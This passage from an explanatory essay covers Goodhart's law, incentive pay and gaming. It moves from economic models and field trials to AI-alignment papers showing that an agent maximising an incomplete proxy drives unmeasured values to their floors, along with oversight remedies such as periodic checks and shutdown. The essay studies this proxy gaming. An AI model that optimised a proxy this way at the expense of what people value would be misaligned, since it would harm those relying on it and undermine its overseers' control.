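| Substitutes, reasoning worth more: ρ = 0.5, B₁ = 1, B₂ = 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, the reward reduces the pupils' teaching in reasoning by a third, but it is still worthwhile because their teaching in basics increases by two-thirds. When the tasks are complements, the best rate is 1.5. This is higher than the value of a unit of basics in itself because paying for basics is also the only way to get more teaching in reasoning.

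In the last row, each extra unit of basics is worth 1 and displaces reasoning worth 1.5 (half a unit), so any reward lowers the surplus. At b = 0.5 it would fall from 4 to 3.5. The formula gives a best rate of −0.5, which is a fine for each point scored. If the teacher responded as the equations assume, the surplus would rise to 4.17. But he could avoid the fine by telling pupils to leave answers blank, which takes no effort and does not improve their reasoning. Holmström and Milgrom note that where an agent can spoil his own results without effort, the best incentive for a useful activity can be zero even if the principal measures it perfectly.

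The analysis so far assumes that nobody can measure reasoning. Suppose instead that a second exam measures it, perhaps with error, while the exam in basics is exact. In the substitutes case with B₁ = B₂ = 1, the best reward for basics is 1 if the reasoning exam is also exact, 0.75 if its error makes rσ² equal to 1, and 0.5 if it is too noisy to be useful. The exam in basics is exact in all three cases, so a principal who considers only that exam's quality will set the reward for basics too high when the reasoning exam is noisy.

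### When the best reward is none

Home remodelling contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and miserable and such clauses are common in commercial construction. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is that the homeowner also wants courtesy, good advice and attention to detail, which she can't measure, and that rewarding punctuality would draw effort from these. They prove that under four assumptions her best contract is a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

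The builder minds an hour of work equally whether he spends it on care or on keeping to the schedule, so the two are perfect substitutes. Without care the job is worth nothing, however punctual he is. He will work some number of hours, say ten, for the fixed fee alone. He doesn't mind how he divides those hours, so he divides them as the homeowner asks.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose the value of the job is the hours of care times the hours spent on the schedule. Under a fixed fee, the homeowner asks for five of each and gets a job worth 25. If she adds a tiny bonus for punctuality, b = 0.01, an hour on the schedule pays the contractor slightly more than an hour of care and is no more tiring. He therefore spends every hour on the schedule, and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for punctuality would make him ignore the schedule, which she could have asked him to do under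 the fixed fee.

The whole result depends on a tie. In the first teacher example, a slightly higher b broke a tie in the principal's favour. For the homeowner, any change in b breaks the tie in a way that hurts her. It is therefore worth checking how much of the result still holds when each assumption is dropped.

The assumption of perfect substitution matters least, because the best rate falls smoothly to zero as the tasks become closer substitutes. In the teacher example with B₁ = B₂ = 1, the best rate is 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and adds 0.17 to the surplus. When ρ is 0.9, the best rate is 0.1 and adds less than 0.03. A fixed wage is therefore nearly right for tasks that are nearly perfect substitutes. Holmström and Milgrom make a similar point in a footnote, where they say that with quadratic costs an employee's commission need not be zero but is always smaller than an independent contractor's.

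A fixed fee can also be better than a bonus when care is not indispensable. Suppose the hours add up, with an hour on the schedule worth 1 and an hour of care worth 2, and that working x hours beyond the first ten costs the builder x²/2. Under a fixed fee he spends ten hours on care, for a surplus of 20. The best bonus is b = 1, which gets eleven hours on the schedule and a surplus of only 10.5. The bonus would be better if an hour of care were worth less than 1.05, because she would then give up very little by having him neglect it. The fixed fee is better as long as the ten hours he works without a bonus, divided well between the tasks, are worth more than the largest surplus she could get from a builder who did only the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom use a similar condition in a second proposition, about employees who look after a firm's equipment.

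The conclusion can reverse if the builder does little work without a bonus. Suppose he will work T hours for the fixed fee, and care is again worth 2 an hour. The fee then yields 2T and the best bonus yields T + 0.5. The bonus is better when T is below half an hour, because he then has little effort to divert from care. If care is indispensable and he does no work without a bonus, neither contract gets her any care, and she should not hire him.

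The most fragile assumption is that the builder follows the homeowner's wishes when he is indifferent. A builder who slightly prefers to keep to the schedule, perhaps because another customer is waiting, will skip the care even under a fixed fee. If he slightly prefers careful work, he will neglect the schedule, and the homeowner will want to offer a small bonus for punctuality, just large enough to make him indifferent again. She would have to know his preference exactly to set the bonus correctly.

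Holmström and Milgrom mention a competing explanation for real building contracts, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and each change would void a deadline. They attribute the clauses in commercial contracts to the work being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and check quality.

### Changing the job instead of the rate

If tasks compete for the agent's attention, the principal can encourage the unmeasured one by giving him less reason to do the others. She can lower b or forbid the competing activity. Holmström and Milgrom predict that an employer will let a salesperson on commission run more personal errands during working hours than a clerk on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work.

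The leader can also divide the work differently. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should get the rest. A school could pay one teacher by results to teach basic skills and have another, whose pay doesn't depend on results, teach reasoning. The bonus then can't draw effort from reasoning to basic skills, provided the two can be taught at different times.

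She can also give the agent ownership of what she cannot measure. At the time of the paper, fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept what remained, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive. Holmström and Milgrom argue that the franchisee can safely be given a strong incentive to sell because he also bears the loss if he runs the restaurant down. A hired manager with the same incentive would neglect the restaurant's upkeep and reputation. Studies of sales forces in the electronics industry also fit the theory, since firms tended to use their own employees rather than outside agents where individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns are consistent with the model, but the contracts were not randomly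 assigned, and firms may choose them for other reasons.

### Trade-offs and slack

An agent has to give up one thing for another only if he can't have more of both. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, bases an explanation of Goodhart's law on this point in *Constructing Goodhart*. His example is the old story of Soviet factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because planners judged them by the number they produced. If a factory starts with a mould that makes giant, useless nails, switching to a smaller mould gives it more nails and better ones. Buying another machine increases the number without affecting size or strength. Pushing for more nails must harm the other qualities only when the factory has reached a Pareto optimum, where nothing can get better without something else getting worse.

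Even there, the harm to the other qualities may be worth it for a while. A needlessly perfectionist factory makes too few nails, and a push for quantity helps until it overshoots. Wentworth expects most real organisations to be at or near a Pareto optimum, because people quickly agree to changes that have no drawback, leaving only trade-offs to argue about.

A commenter on the essay offers a small model, which its author simplifies. As in Neth's example, someone wants x + y to be large and raises only x, but here the point (x, y) must stay inside a circle centred on zero. Suppose the circle's radius is the square root of 2 and he starts from x = y = 0.5. He can raise x to about 1.32 without lowering y, which increases the total from 1 to 1.82. After that, each gain in x forces y down, and the total falls to 1.41, so he would have done better to stop when he reached the edge.

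Slack of this sort does not necessarily protect an organisation that pays for one task, because the agent decides how to use it and takes his own effort into account. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the teacher on a fixed wage has already settled on the mix that suits him best. He values the idle afternoons that an observer might think could go to reasoning, so when a bonus makes him busier with basics, he protects what remains of them by cutting reasoning.

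### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment in which they could observe the unrewarded task, quality, but the employer could not. Between 2009 and 2012 they held nine sessions in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts for GPS devices. The managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker.

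A session usually lasted three days. On the first day the workers did their jobs normally. On the second, a random half received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 percent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day the two halves swapped. The bonuses came to about 40 percent of base pay.

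Output rose by 25.6 percent over the first day with the bonus and by 9.4 percent with the encouraging letter, so the money accounts for about 16 percentage points. The defect rate was 72 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone, but defects were rare. The raw averages were 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus, a difference that is only marginally significant. The evidence is stronger when Hong and colleagues compare each worker with herself.

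They report that output net of defects went up. Whether the employer benefits depends on B₂, here the harm that a defect does. Under the rough assumption that each unit can have only one defect, a defect would have to do enough harm to offset the value of more than 20 good units before it cancelled the gain in output. That seems unlikely for a wall clock, but perhaps not for a burglar alarm. The comparison also leaves out the burden of the extra effort on the workers.

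Almost all of the effect came from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose 29 percent more with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate rose 97 percent more. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues explain that extra effort gets increasingly hard, so a further bonus barely changes the behaviour of someone already working hard for a piece rate. Their theory also implies that piece-rate workers had sacrificed some quality before the experiment began, so the lack of a significant change in defects does not show that piece rates are harmless to quality. The contrast between the two groups is weaker evidence than the effect of the bonus itself, because the factories made different products and base pay was not assigned at random.

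The encouraging letter raised the output of flat-wage workers by 21 percent. Comparing each worker with her own first day showed that the letter did not increase defects across all workers. The factories evidently had slack, since workers could produce more at the same quality. With the bonus, workers raised output further but let quality fall, because the bonus rewarded only quantity.

### Why many studies find no trade-off

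Hong and colleagues report that earlier studies had found mixed and mostly weak evidence of workers sacrificing quality for quantity. They suspect this is because the employer could usually see the quality. The windshield fitters who did so well on piece rates, for instance, had to replace any faulty windshield at their own expense. Two members of Hong's team had worked on such studies before. In one experiment, in a factory they later used again, workers were paid for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality did not fall.

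They also cite an economics journal that paid its referees to send in reports on time. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. But their reports to the authors, to whom they were anonymous, became slightly shorter. A principal may therefore be able to limit substitution by watching a task she doesn't pay for. The formula allows for this if we count the agent's concern for his reputation or future job as part of what he gains from that task.

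Workers may also guess how closely their employer is watching. In an experiment by Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, people on piece rates did better work than people on a flat wage. Organizations and Markets' *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (2015) suggests that workers who are unsure how well their employer can monitor them may take a piece rate as a sign that she monitors well. If so, paying for quantity also makes workers fear being caught doing poor work, an effect that would presumably fade as they learned that nobody was checking.

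### Teachers in India and Kenya

The theory began with schools, and the largest trial in schools went against its more pessimistic prediction. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on the average improvement of their own pupils in maths and language. In another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus based on the whole school's improvement. The remaining 100 were the comparison group. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary.

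After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which carried no bonus. Scores in those two subjects should have fallen if teachers had taken time from them.

Pupils in the bonus schools did about as well in science and social studies as one would expect from their maths and language scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman infer that teachers did nothing different in the unrewarded subjects, and that children who read better learned more from the same lessons. In the terms of the model, B₁ is large because teaching a child to read has benefits outside the language exam. The subjects need not be cost complements, so C₁₂ need not be negative.

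They had also given two reasons in advance why a bonus might work in India even if tasks compete. The first, from the economist Derek Neal, is that incentive pay is more attractive where teachers do little without it, as in the builder example with few unpaid hours. An earlier survey had found that on any given day a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. The second is that preparing for exams may be close to ordinary good practice in Indian schools, so little is lost when teachers do more of it.

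The design also helped. Outside teams ran the tests, and because every pupil's improvement counted, teachers had no reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. The results may not carry over to schools where teachers already work hard or where the exam is narrower. Two American trials that Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite found that performance pay had no effect on learning.

Teacher absence in western Kenya was about 20 percent, so teachers there also had room to work more, yet the prizes did not produce comparable gains outside the rewarded exams. Glewwe and colleagues note that they found no losses either, as they might have if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes. But their data can't rule out a modest loss, because the estimated second-year effect on the exam without prizes was −0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.13.

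The difference between the two countries remains unexplained. The Kenyan prizes went to whole schools, which may weaken each teacher's incentive. In India, the shared bonus was only about half as effective as the individual one after two years, but it still raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations. The Kenyan scheme was also openly temporary, so its teachers had less reason to invest in slow improvements.

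As in Kenya, the reward in India did not bring teachers to school more often. Evidence on what they did instead comes partly from interviews, which call for caution because three-quarters of the Kenyan teachers said they had set more homework, while their pupils reported no change. In India, where interviewers asked both groups the same questions, 64 percent of teachers in bonus schools described some special preparation for the tests, against 32 percent in the other schools, and 16 percent mentioned extra classes outside school hours, against 5 percent. Kenyan teachers also hold their preparation sessions outside school hours, in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. These sessions take time from a teacher's family or farm, but they need not reduce the teaching of subjects that earn no bonus.

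## Gaming with and without a limit

Every model of gaming needs something to limit how much the agent games. Teachers who drill their pupils in the evenings, for example, have only so many evenings. In the basic model the limit is rising cost, and in the builder's case it is a fixed number of hours. Fixed hours don't protect the unmeasured part of the job, though, since a tiny bonus was enough to make the builder spend every hour on the schedule.

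### When nothing stops the agent

Suppose a brand pays a social-media influencer b for each view, and he can buy fake views at a constant price of k each. If b is below k, he buys none. If b is above k, he earns b − k on every fake view, so he always gains by buying one more and has no finite best response.

Let V = e and M = e + g, where g is the number of fake views, and let the agent's cost be e²/2 + kg. When k is below 1, the brand's best rate is b = k, the highest rate at which the agent has no reason to cheat. The surplus is then k − k²/2, which is 0.42 if a fake view costs the agent 0.6 and 0.18 if it costs 0.2. In the basic model, the principal loses very little by setting a rate slightly above the best one. Here, if k = 0.2, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.21 leads the agent to add fake views until the brand can no longer pay for them.

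An agent rewarded for passing a threshold has a reason to stop there, since he gains nothing by going further. But the principal may still get no work from him. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies promotion through a series of thresholds. In a simulation where real improvement cost 1 per unit, no series of thresholds produced any improvement once gaming cost less than 0.28 per unit.

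### A cap on gaming

Many ways of gaming a measure have a limit. Coaching pupils never to leave a question blank has no further effect once they answer every question. Schools in Kenya could gain by getting more pupils to sit the exam, but only until every enrolled pupil sat it.

To include this, take the basic model with γ = 1 and suppose that g cannot exceed a cap, G. The agent still chooses e = b. He also chooses g = b until b reaches G, and after that g stays at G. Any further increase in b brings only more work. For b above G, the surplus is

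b − b²/2 − G²/2,

which peaks at b = 1, as if gaming did not exist. The cost of gaming, G²/2, is now a fixed charge.

| Cap G | Surplus at b = 0.5 | Surplus at b = 1 | Best b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaming) | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.455 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best pay rate b is 1 when the gaming cap G is below about 0.71 (the square root of one half), and it drops abruptly to 0.5 above that. With a cap of 0.3, the principal gets 0.455, compared with 0.25 when gaming has no cap. The usual advice to weaken incentives when people game a measure therefore applies only when the cap is high or absent. When the cap is low, the principal does better to pay the full rate and accept the gaming.

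She may have trouble discovering this by experiment. With a cap of 0.6, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the surplus from 0.25 to 0.24, and a cautious principal would stop there, although the surplus would rise to 0.32 at b = 1. She also can't detect the cap from a pilot scheme with weak rewards, because at b = 0.2 the agent does 0.2 units of gaming whether the cap is 0.3 or there is none. She loses 0.25 if she wrongly assumes a cap of 0.3 and sets b = 1, but only 0.125 if she wrongly assumes there is no cap and sets b = 0.5. Between these two rates, she should therefore choose b = 1 only if she is at least two-thirds sure of the cap.

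A cap on gaming matters even more when gaming does damage. If each unit of gaming destroys one unit of true value, the best choice in the basic model is to offer no reward. With a cap of 0.3, b = 1 gives a surplus of 0.5 − 0.045 − 0.3 = 0.155. Weaker incentives, with b between 0 and about 0.44, are worse than no reward, because the agent does most or all of the damage before he works enough to make up for it.

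These figures assume that the principal can recover the bonus through a lower salary. At b = 1 and G = 0.3, she pays a bonus of 1.3 for work worth 1. If she can't set a negative salary and pays for every point, the cap doesn't help her, and her best choice is b = 0.25, as it was without a cap. She does better by paying only for points above 0.3, the most that gaming alone can produce. At b = 0.5 she then keeps 0.25, the most she could keep if gaming were impossible.

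### Floors under what nobody measures

A cap limits how far the agent can raise the measure by gaming. A floor limits how far he can run down everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model in which the size of the loss depends on such floors. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and make these assumptions:

- The true value V, which they call U, is continuous and rises with every attribute.
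- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor.
- The measure M depends on fewer than L attributes, and it is continuous and rises with each of these.
- The agent starts from a given state and changes it gradually, pushing M towards the highest feasible level, or upwards forever if there is no highest level.

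The agent has no cost of effort and the principal has no rate b to adjust, so only the limit on resources and the attributes' floors constrain the agent. The first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute that M leaves out ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that M counts.

That need not be a disaster, but their second theorem gives the condition under which it is. For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Since V and C are continuous, this means that the set is bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u.

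Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every measure of the kind described and every attribute k that the measure leaves out, there is a number B such that optimisation is "u-costly" whenever the floor under k is below B. Optimisation is u-costly if V ends no higher than u when M settles at its highest feasible level. If M keeps returning to that level without settling there, V must keep returning to about u or lower.

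Suppose V = −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂), resources limit s₁ + s₂ to at most 2, and the principal rewards only s₁. This example meets the condition. The best state is s₁ = s₂ = 1, where V is about −0.74. If s₂ has a floor of 0, the agent chooses s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0, and V is about −1.1. If the floor is −5, the agent chooses s₁ = 7 and s₂ = −5, and V is about −148. Any level of harm is possible if the floor is low enough. For example, V falls to −1,000 when the floor is about −6.9.

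Now let V = 2s₁ + s₂, with the same resources and reward. With a floor of 0, the agent again chooses (2, 0), where V is 4. With a floor of −5, he chooses (7, −5), where V is 9. Lowering the floor raises V because a unit of s₁ is always worth two units of s₂, however little s₂ is left. The condition fails because the principal could keep trading s₂ for s₁ forever without loss. Even when the condition fails, though, only some measures are safe. If she had rewarded s₂ instead, with a floor of −5 under s₁, V would have fallen to −3, and a lower floor would have reduced it further.

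The condition therefore depends mainly on whether trade-offs get worse as they go on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. They show that the condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that V and C are sums of separate terms and that raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources per unit. In the exponential example, the sensitivity of s₁ is exp(−s₁), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before, while in the linear example the sensitivity stays at 2.

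Neth objects that no V with a lower limit can meet the condition, although a measure can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one attribute that the measure omits above its minimum. Maximising the measure then fails to achieve the highest true value. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and any feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the measure then leads to a worse state than today's.

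In the exponential example with a floor of 0, Actual Balance holds if the starting point is s₁ = s₂ = 1. It fails at s₁ = s₂ = 0.5, where V is about −1.21, because moving to (2, 0) is a slight improvement. Given the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. It is useful because it identifies what the principal needs to find out, namely whether she could tolerate the neglected attribute at its worst.

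### A recommender system with a bounded loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, so the feasible states form a ball of radius 10.

The designers reward revenue and engagement. The agent raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The best feasible total is 20, with all four at 5. The loss is less than a third, and lowering the floor cannot increase it.

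Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the example meets the conditions of their second theorem. The set is compact, but the model also requires C to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares falls as a negative attribute rises towards zero. Pushing well-being below zero would therefore use up resources, so the agent has no reason to do it. In Neth's example of two goods, by contrast, lowering the neglected good always frees resources. Whether the website ends up worse off depends on where it started. If it starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, the total falls from 18 to 14.1, but if it starts with 1, 1, 5 and 5, the total rises from 12 to 14.1.

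### Holding attributes fixed and changing the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to have the agent keep every unmentioned attribute at its present level, which in effect raises each of their floors to that level. If M equals V whenever those attributes are unchanged, any gain in M is then an equal gain in V. On the website that starts with 3, 3, 6 and 6, the agent could raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.7 each, but the total would rise to about 19.5. The remedy assumes that the agent can identify and preserve many attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to implement reliably.

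The second remedy is for the principal to check the state at regular intervals and either change the measure or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, she can guarantee only that nothing changes, by switching the agent off at once, because he might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue before her first check. The model therefore assumes an efficient agent, who reduces the attributes M leaves out only to free resources for those it includes. The principal should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and any small enough change that increases M will also increase V.

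In the exponential example, suppose the world starts at s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 2, where V is about −1.14. A unit of s₁ is worth more than a unit of s₂ there, so she rewards s₁. V rises to −0.74 as the agent moves to (1, 1), and she should stop him at that point. If she does not check until he reaches (1.5, 0.5), V has already fallen to −0.83, and at (2, 0) it is back to its starting value. The remedy therefore requires the agent to move slowly relative to how often she inspects, and to let her change his instructions.

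If the agent also holds the unmentioned attributes fixed, the principal can reach the first-best outcome by always rewarding the most and the least sensitive attributes together. This requires V to be concave and C to be convex, so that she cannot get stuck at an inferior state.

Neth's main objection is that the principal must know how sensitive V is to every attribute in every state. If she could measure all that, she would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead that she stop when things start getting worse, then look for a better measure. She then needs to know only whether V is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the harm takes years to appear or if something else is causing it.

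### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes to the measure is not enough, as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper considers measures that rise with every attribute the principal cares about but may trade the attributes off at different rates than the principal would. It assumes that the feasible states are bounded and considers their frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Some measure of this kind brings V to η or below as the agent's power to optimise grows, if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to the principal.

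In the exponential example with floors of −5, the measure M = 2s₁ + s₂ counts both attributes, yet the agent still goes to (7, −5), where V is −148. The agent can go there because the frontier includes that corner.

Cross and colleagues also consider measures that agree with V almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. The measure gives the correct value for three settings but ranks the fourth, in which two trains collide, as the best, so an agent who maximises it will choose the collision. They also prove that in a continuous world, however strictly the principal limits the average rate of disagreement, some measure within that limit still leads to the worst possible state.

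These proofs show that bad measures exist, but Cross and colleagues make no claim about how likely anyone is to adopt one. They describe the measure in the continuous proof as not particularly natural, since it follows V everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst state. Estimating how much harm a typical measure does requires an assumption about how its errors are distributed.

### Strong selection and the tail of the error

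*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the true value plus an error and examines what happens when only the highest-scoring candidates are kept. Nobody in this setting reacts to the rule, but an agent who searches many possible actions for the one with the highest measure is selecting in the same way.

They first assume that the error is independent of V. The result then depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. For example, to pass a threshold of 10, a candidate with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, while a candidate with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10. The table gives the ratio of their chances of passing.

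| Distribution of the error | Ratio at a threshold of 5 | Ratio at a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 110 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, where the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If the error follows a bell curve, raising the threshold favours the better candidate more and more. If the error is exponential, raising the threshold beyond a certain point makes no further difference. If it follows a power law, huge errors are common enough that true value hardly affects who passes a very high threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when V lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average true value of the selected candidates first rises with the threshold and then falls back towards the population average.

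Among candidates who pass, the measure becomes negatively correlated with V. With the power law in the table and a threshold of 10, passing candidates with V = 0 have an average score of about 16.7, while those with V = 1 average 16. Candidates with lower V need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the average excess over a minimum error grows with that minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99 between M and V, heavy-tailed errors may make it counterproductive to keep less than the top 14 percent. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These estimates depend on V being bounded. In one of their calculations, V also had a power-law tail, though a lighter one than the error's, and the harm began only at about one candidate in four million. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation between M and V among the top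 candidates approaches 1.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions of both results, still for independent errors. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with V's, the average of V returns to its value without selection as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. They call the first case catastrophic, although the principal ends up no worse off than if she had picked at random. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the word only for an average that falls without limit.

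A cap on gaming rules out the heavy-tailed case. If V lies between 0 and 1 and no error can exceed 0.3, every candidate who scores above 1.2 has a true value above 0.9. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded measure can prevent the failure they describe. Without a cap, a principal can select less strictly. Cross and colleagues mention the quantiliser, a design that picks at random from, say, the top tenth of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

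### When errors go with low true value

Harm can be unlimited only if the error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. The highest scores then come mostly from candidates with very low V, and the average V of those selected falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Gaming could plausibly produce this pattern, since an agent who spends all their effort on gaming does no work.

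Majka and El-Mhamdi examine two kinds of dependence. The first is the benign case, where V and the error both follow bell curves. Let a be the variance of V, c its covariance with the error and d the variance of the error. For a high threshold m, the average of V among those selected is close to

m(a + c)/(a + d + 2c).

With a = 4 and d = 1, this is 0.8m when c is 0, about 0.71m when c is 1, and m when c is −1. They assume that V varies more than the error, but the formula shows that a weaker condition is enough. Since a + c is the covariance of V with the measure, V rises with the threshold whenever V and the measure were already positively correlated.

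In the second case, V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the largest errors tend to occur with the smallest values of V. As the threshold rises, the average V among those selected falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the usual lesson. This is partly because the comparison uses equal thresholds, and fewer candidates pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter. If the principal instead keeps the top one in a million, their average V is about a millionth under either tail. The relationship between the errors and V therefore matters at least as much as how large the errors get.

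### How capable the agent is

In the selection results, the danger comes from stricter selection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a similar argument about an agent's ability, and examines how much information a measure must contain to be safe when a very capable agent maximises it. Its first baseline is the best that an agent can do if he knows nothing about the world or the principal's wishes. His actions will mostly be harmless, like those of an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second baseline is the best result when a capable agent maximises a goal unrelated to the principal's. The paper assumes that the second is much worse than the first, and calls an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a chosen threshold between them.

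To stay above the threshold, the measure must carry a minimum number of bits of information about the true goal. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if he tried. The second factor is needed because a safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the principal has to supply a long list of alternatives.

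Suppose true value runs from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an unrelated goal (the average plus half a standard deviation) is 0.001. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the measure needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. The paper reaches astronomical numbers by assuming large values for two quantities that nobody has measured. It supposes that specifying one safe outcome for an agent that maintains software might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

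The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences are not independent in this way, since someone who dislikes one kind of blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The paper argues that the bound would remain very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping them barely shortens the list.

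The more hopeful result is the paper's Goldilocks' Law, in which the agent maximises λ times the measure minus a penalty for departing from his harmless default behaviour. Much like b, λ sets how hard he pursues the measure relative to a cost. For any positive number of bits, there is a measure with at most that much information, and a value of λ, that together do better than the default. This requires only that some of the default policies that look equally good may in fact be better than others.

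This resembles the basic model, where a small enough reward is always better than none if gaming only wastes time. But weak pressure is not necessarily safe with the measure the principal already has. When gaming was capped at 0.3 and destroyed as much as work created, a weak reward was harmful, although a strong one was beneficial. The theorem guarantees that a suitable measure and λ exist, but it gives no way to find them and no estimate of the gain.

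## Several measures and several ways to game

Most principals have more than one measure, and most agents know more than one way to raise each. A second measure can be very useful to the principal even if it would be a poor one alone. But a single new trick that raises all her measures can leave her with no rule that gets the agent to do real work.

### Combining measures

In the many-task model, f and q list what a unit of each task adds to the true value and to the measure. Suppose there is a second measure, and let p list what a unit of each task adds to it. If the principal pays b₁ per unit of the first measure and b₂ per unit of the second, the agent chooses

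a = b₁q + b₂p.

The first-best is a = f. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can reach it exactly when f is a weighted sum of q and p. If f is not such a sum, she can still get him to choose any point on the plane that contains q and p, and she chooses the point nearest to f, its projection onto that plane. Her share of the first-best surplus is the squared cosine of the angle between f and its projection. Feltham and Xie (1994) derived the best rates for any number of measures, and Budde's *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (2007) added the geometry.

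The teacher in the earlier example can explain, correct homework or drill, with f = (2, 2, 0) and q = (2, 1, 2). With the exam as the only measure, the surplus was 2 out of a possible 4. The table shows what each of two second measures would add.

| Second measure | Its response p | Best b₁ | Best b₂ | Explaining, homework, drilling | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 | – | 1.33, 0.67, 1.33 | 2 |
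| Amount of homework corrected | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Score on questions from old exams | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |

Scores on the old questions respond mainly to drilling, so rewarding them alone would yield a surplus of only 0.4. But because they respond mainly to drilling, the district can use them to correct the exam score. It pays the teacher 2 for each point on the exam and deducts 2 for each point on the old questions, so the teacher gains nothing by drilling.

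But the teacher can again escape the negative rate by telling pupils to leave questions blank. If the district rules out negative rates, its best choice is to ignore the old questions, and the surplus goes back to 2.

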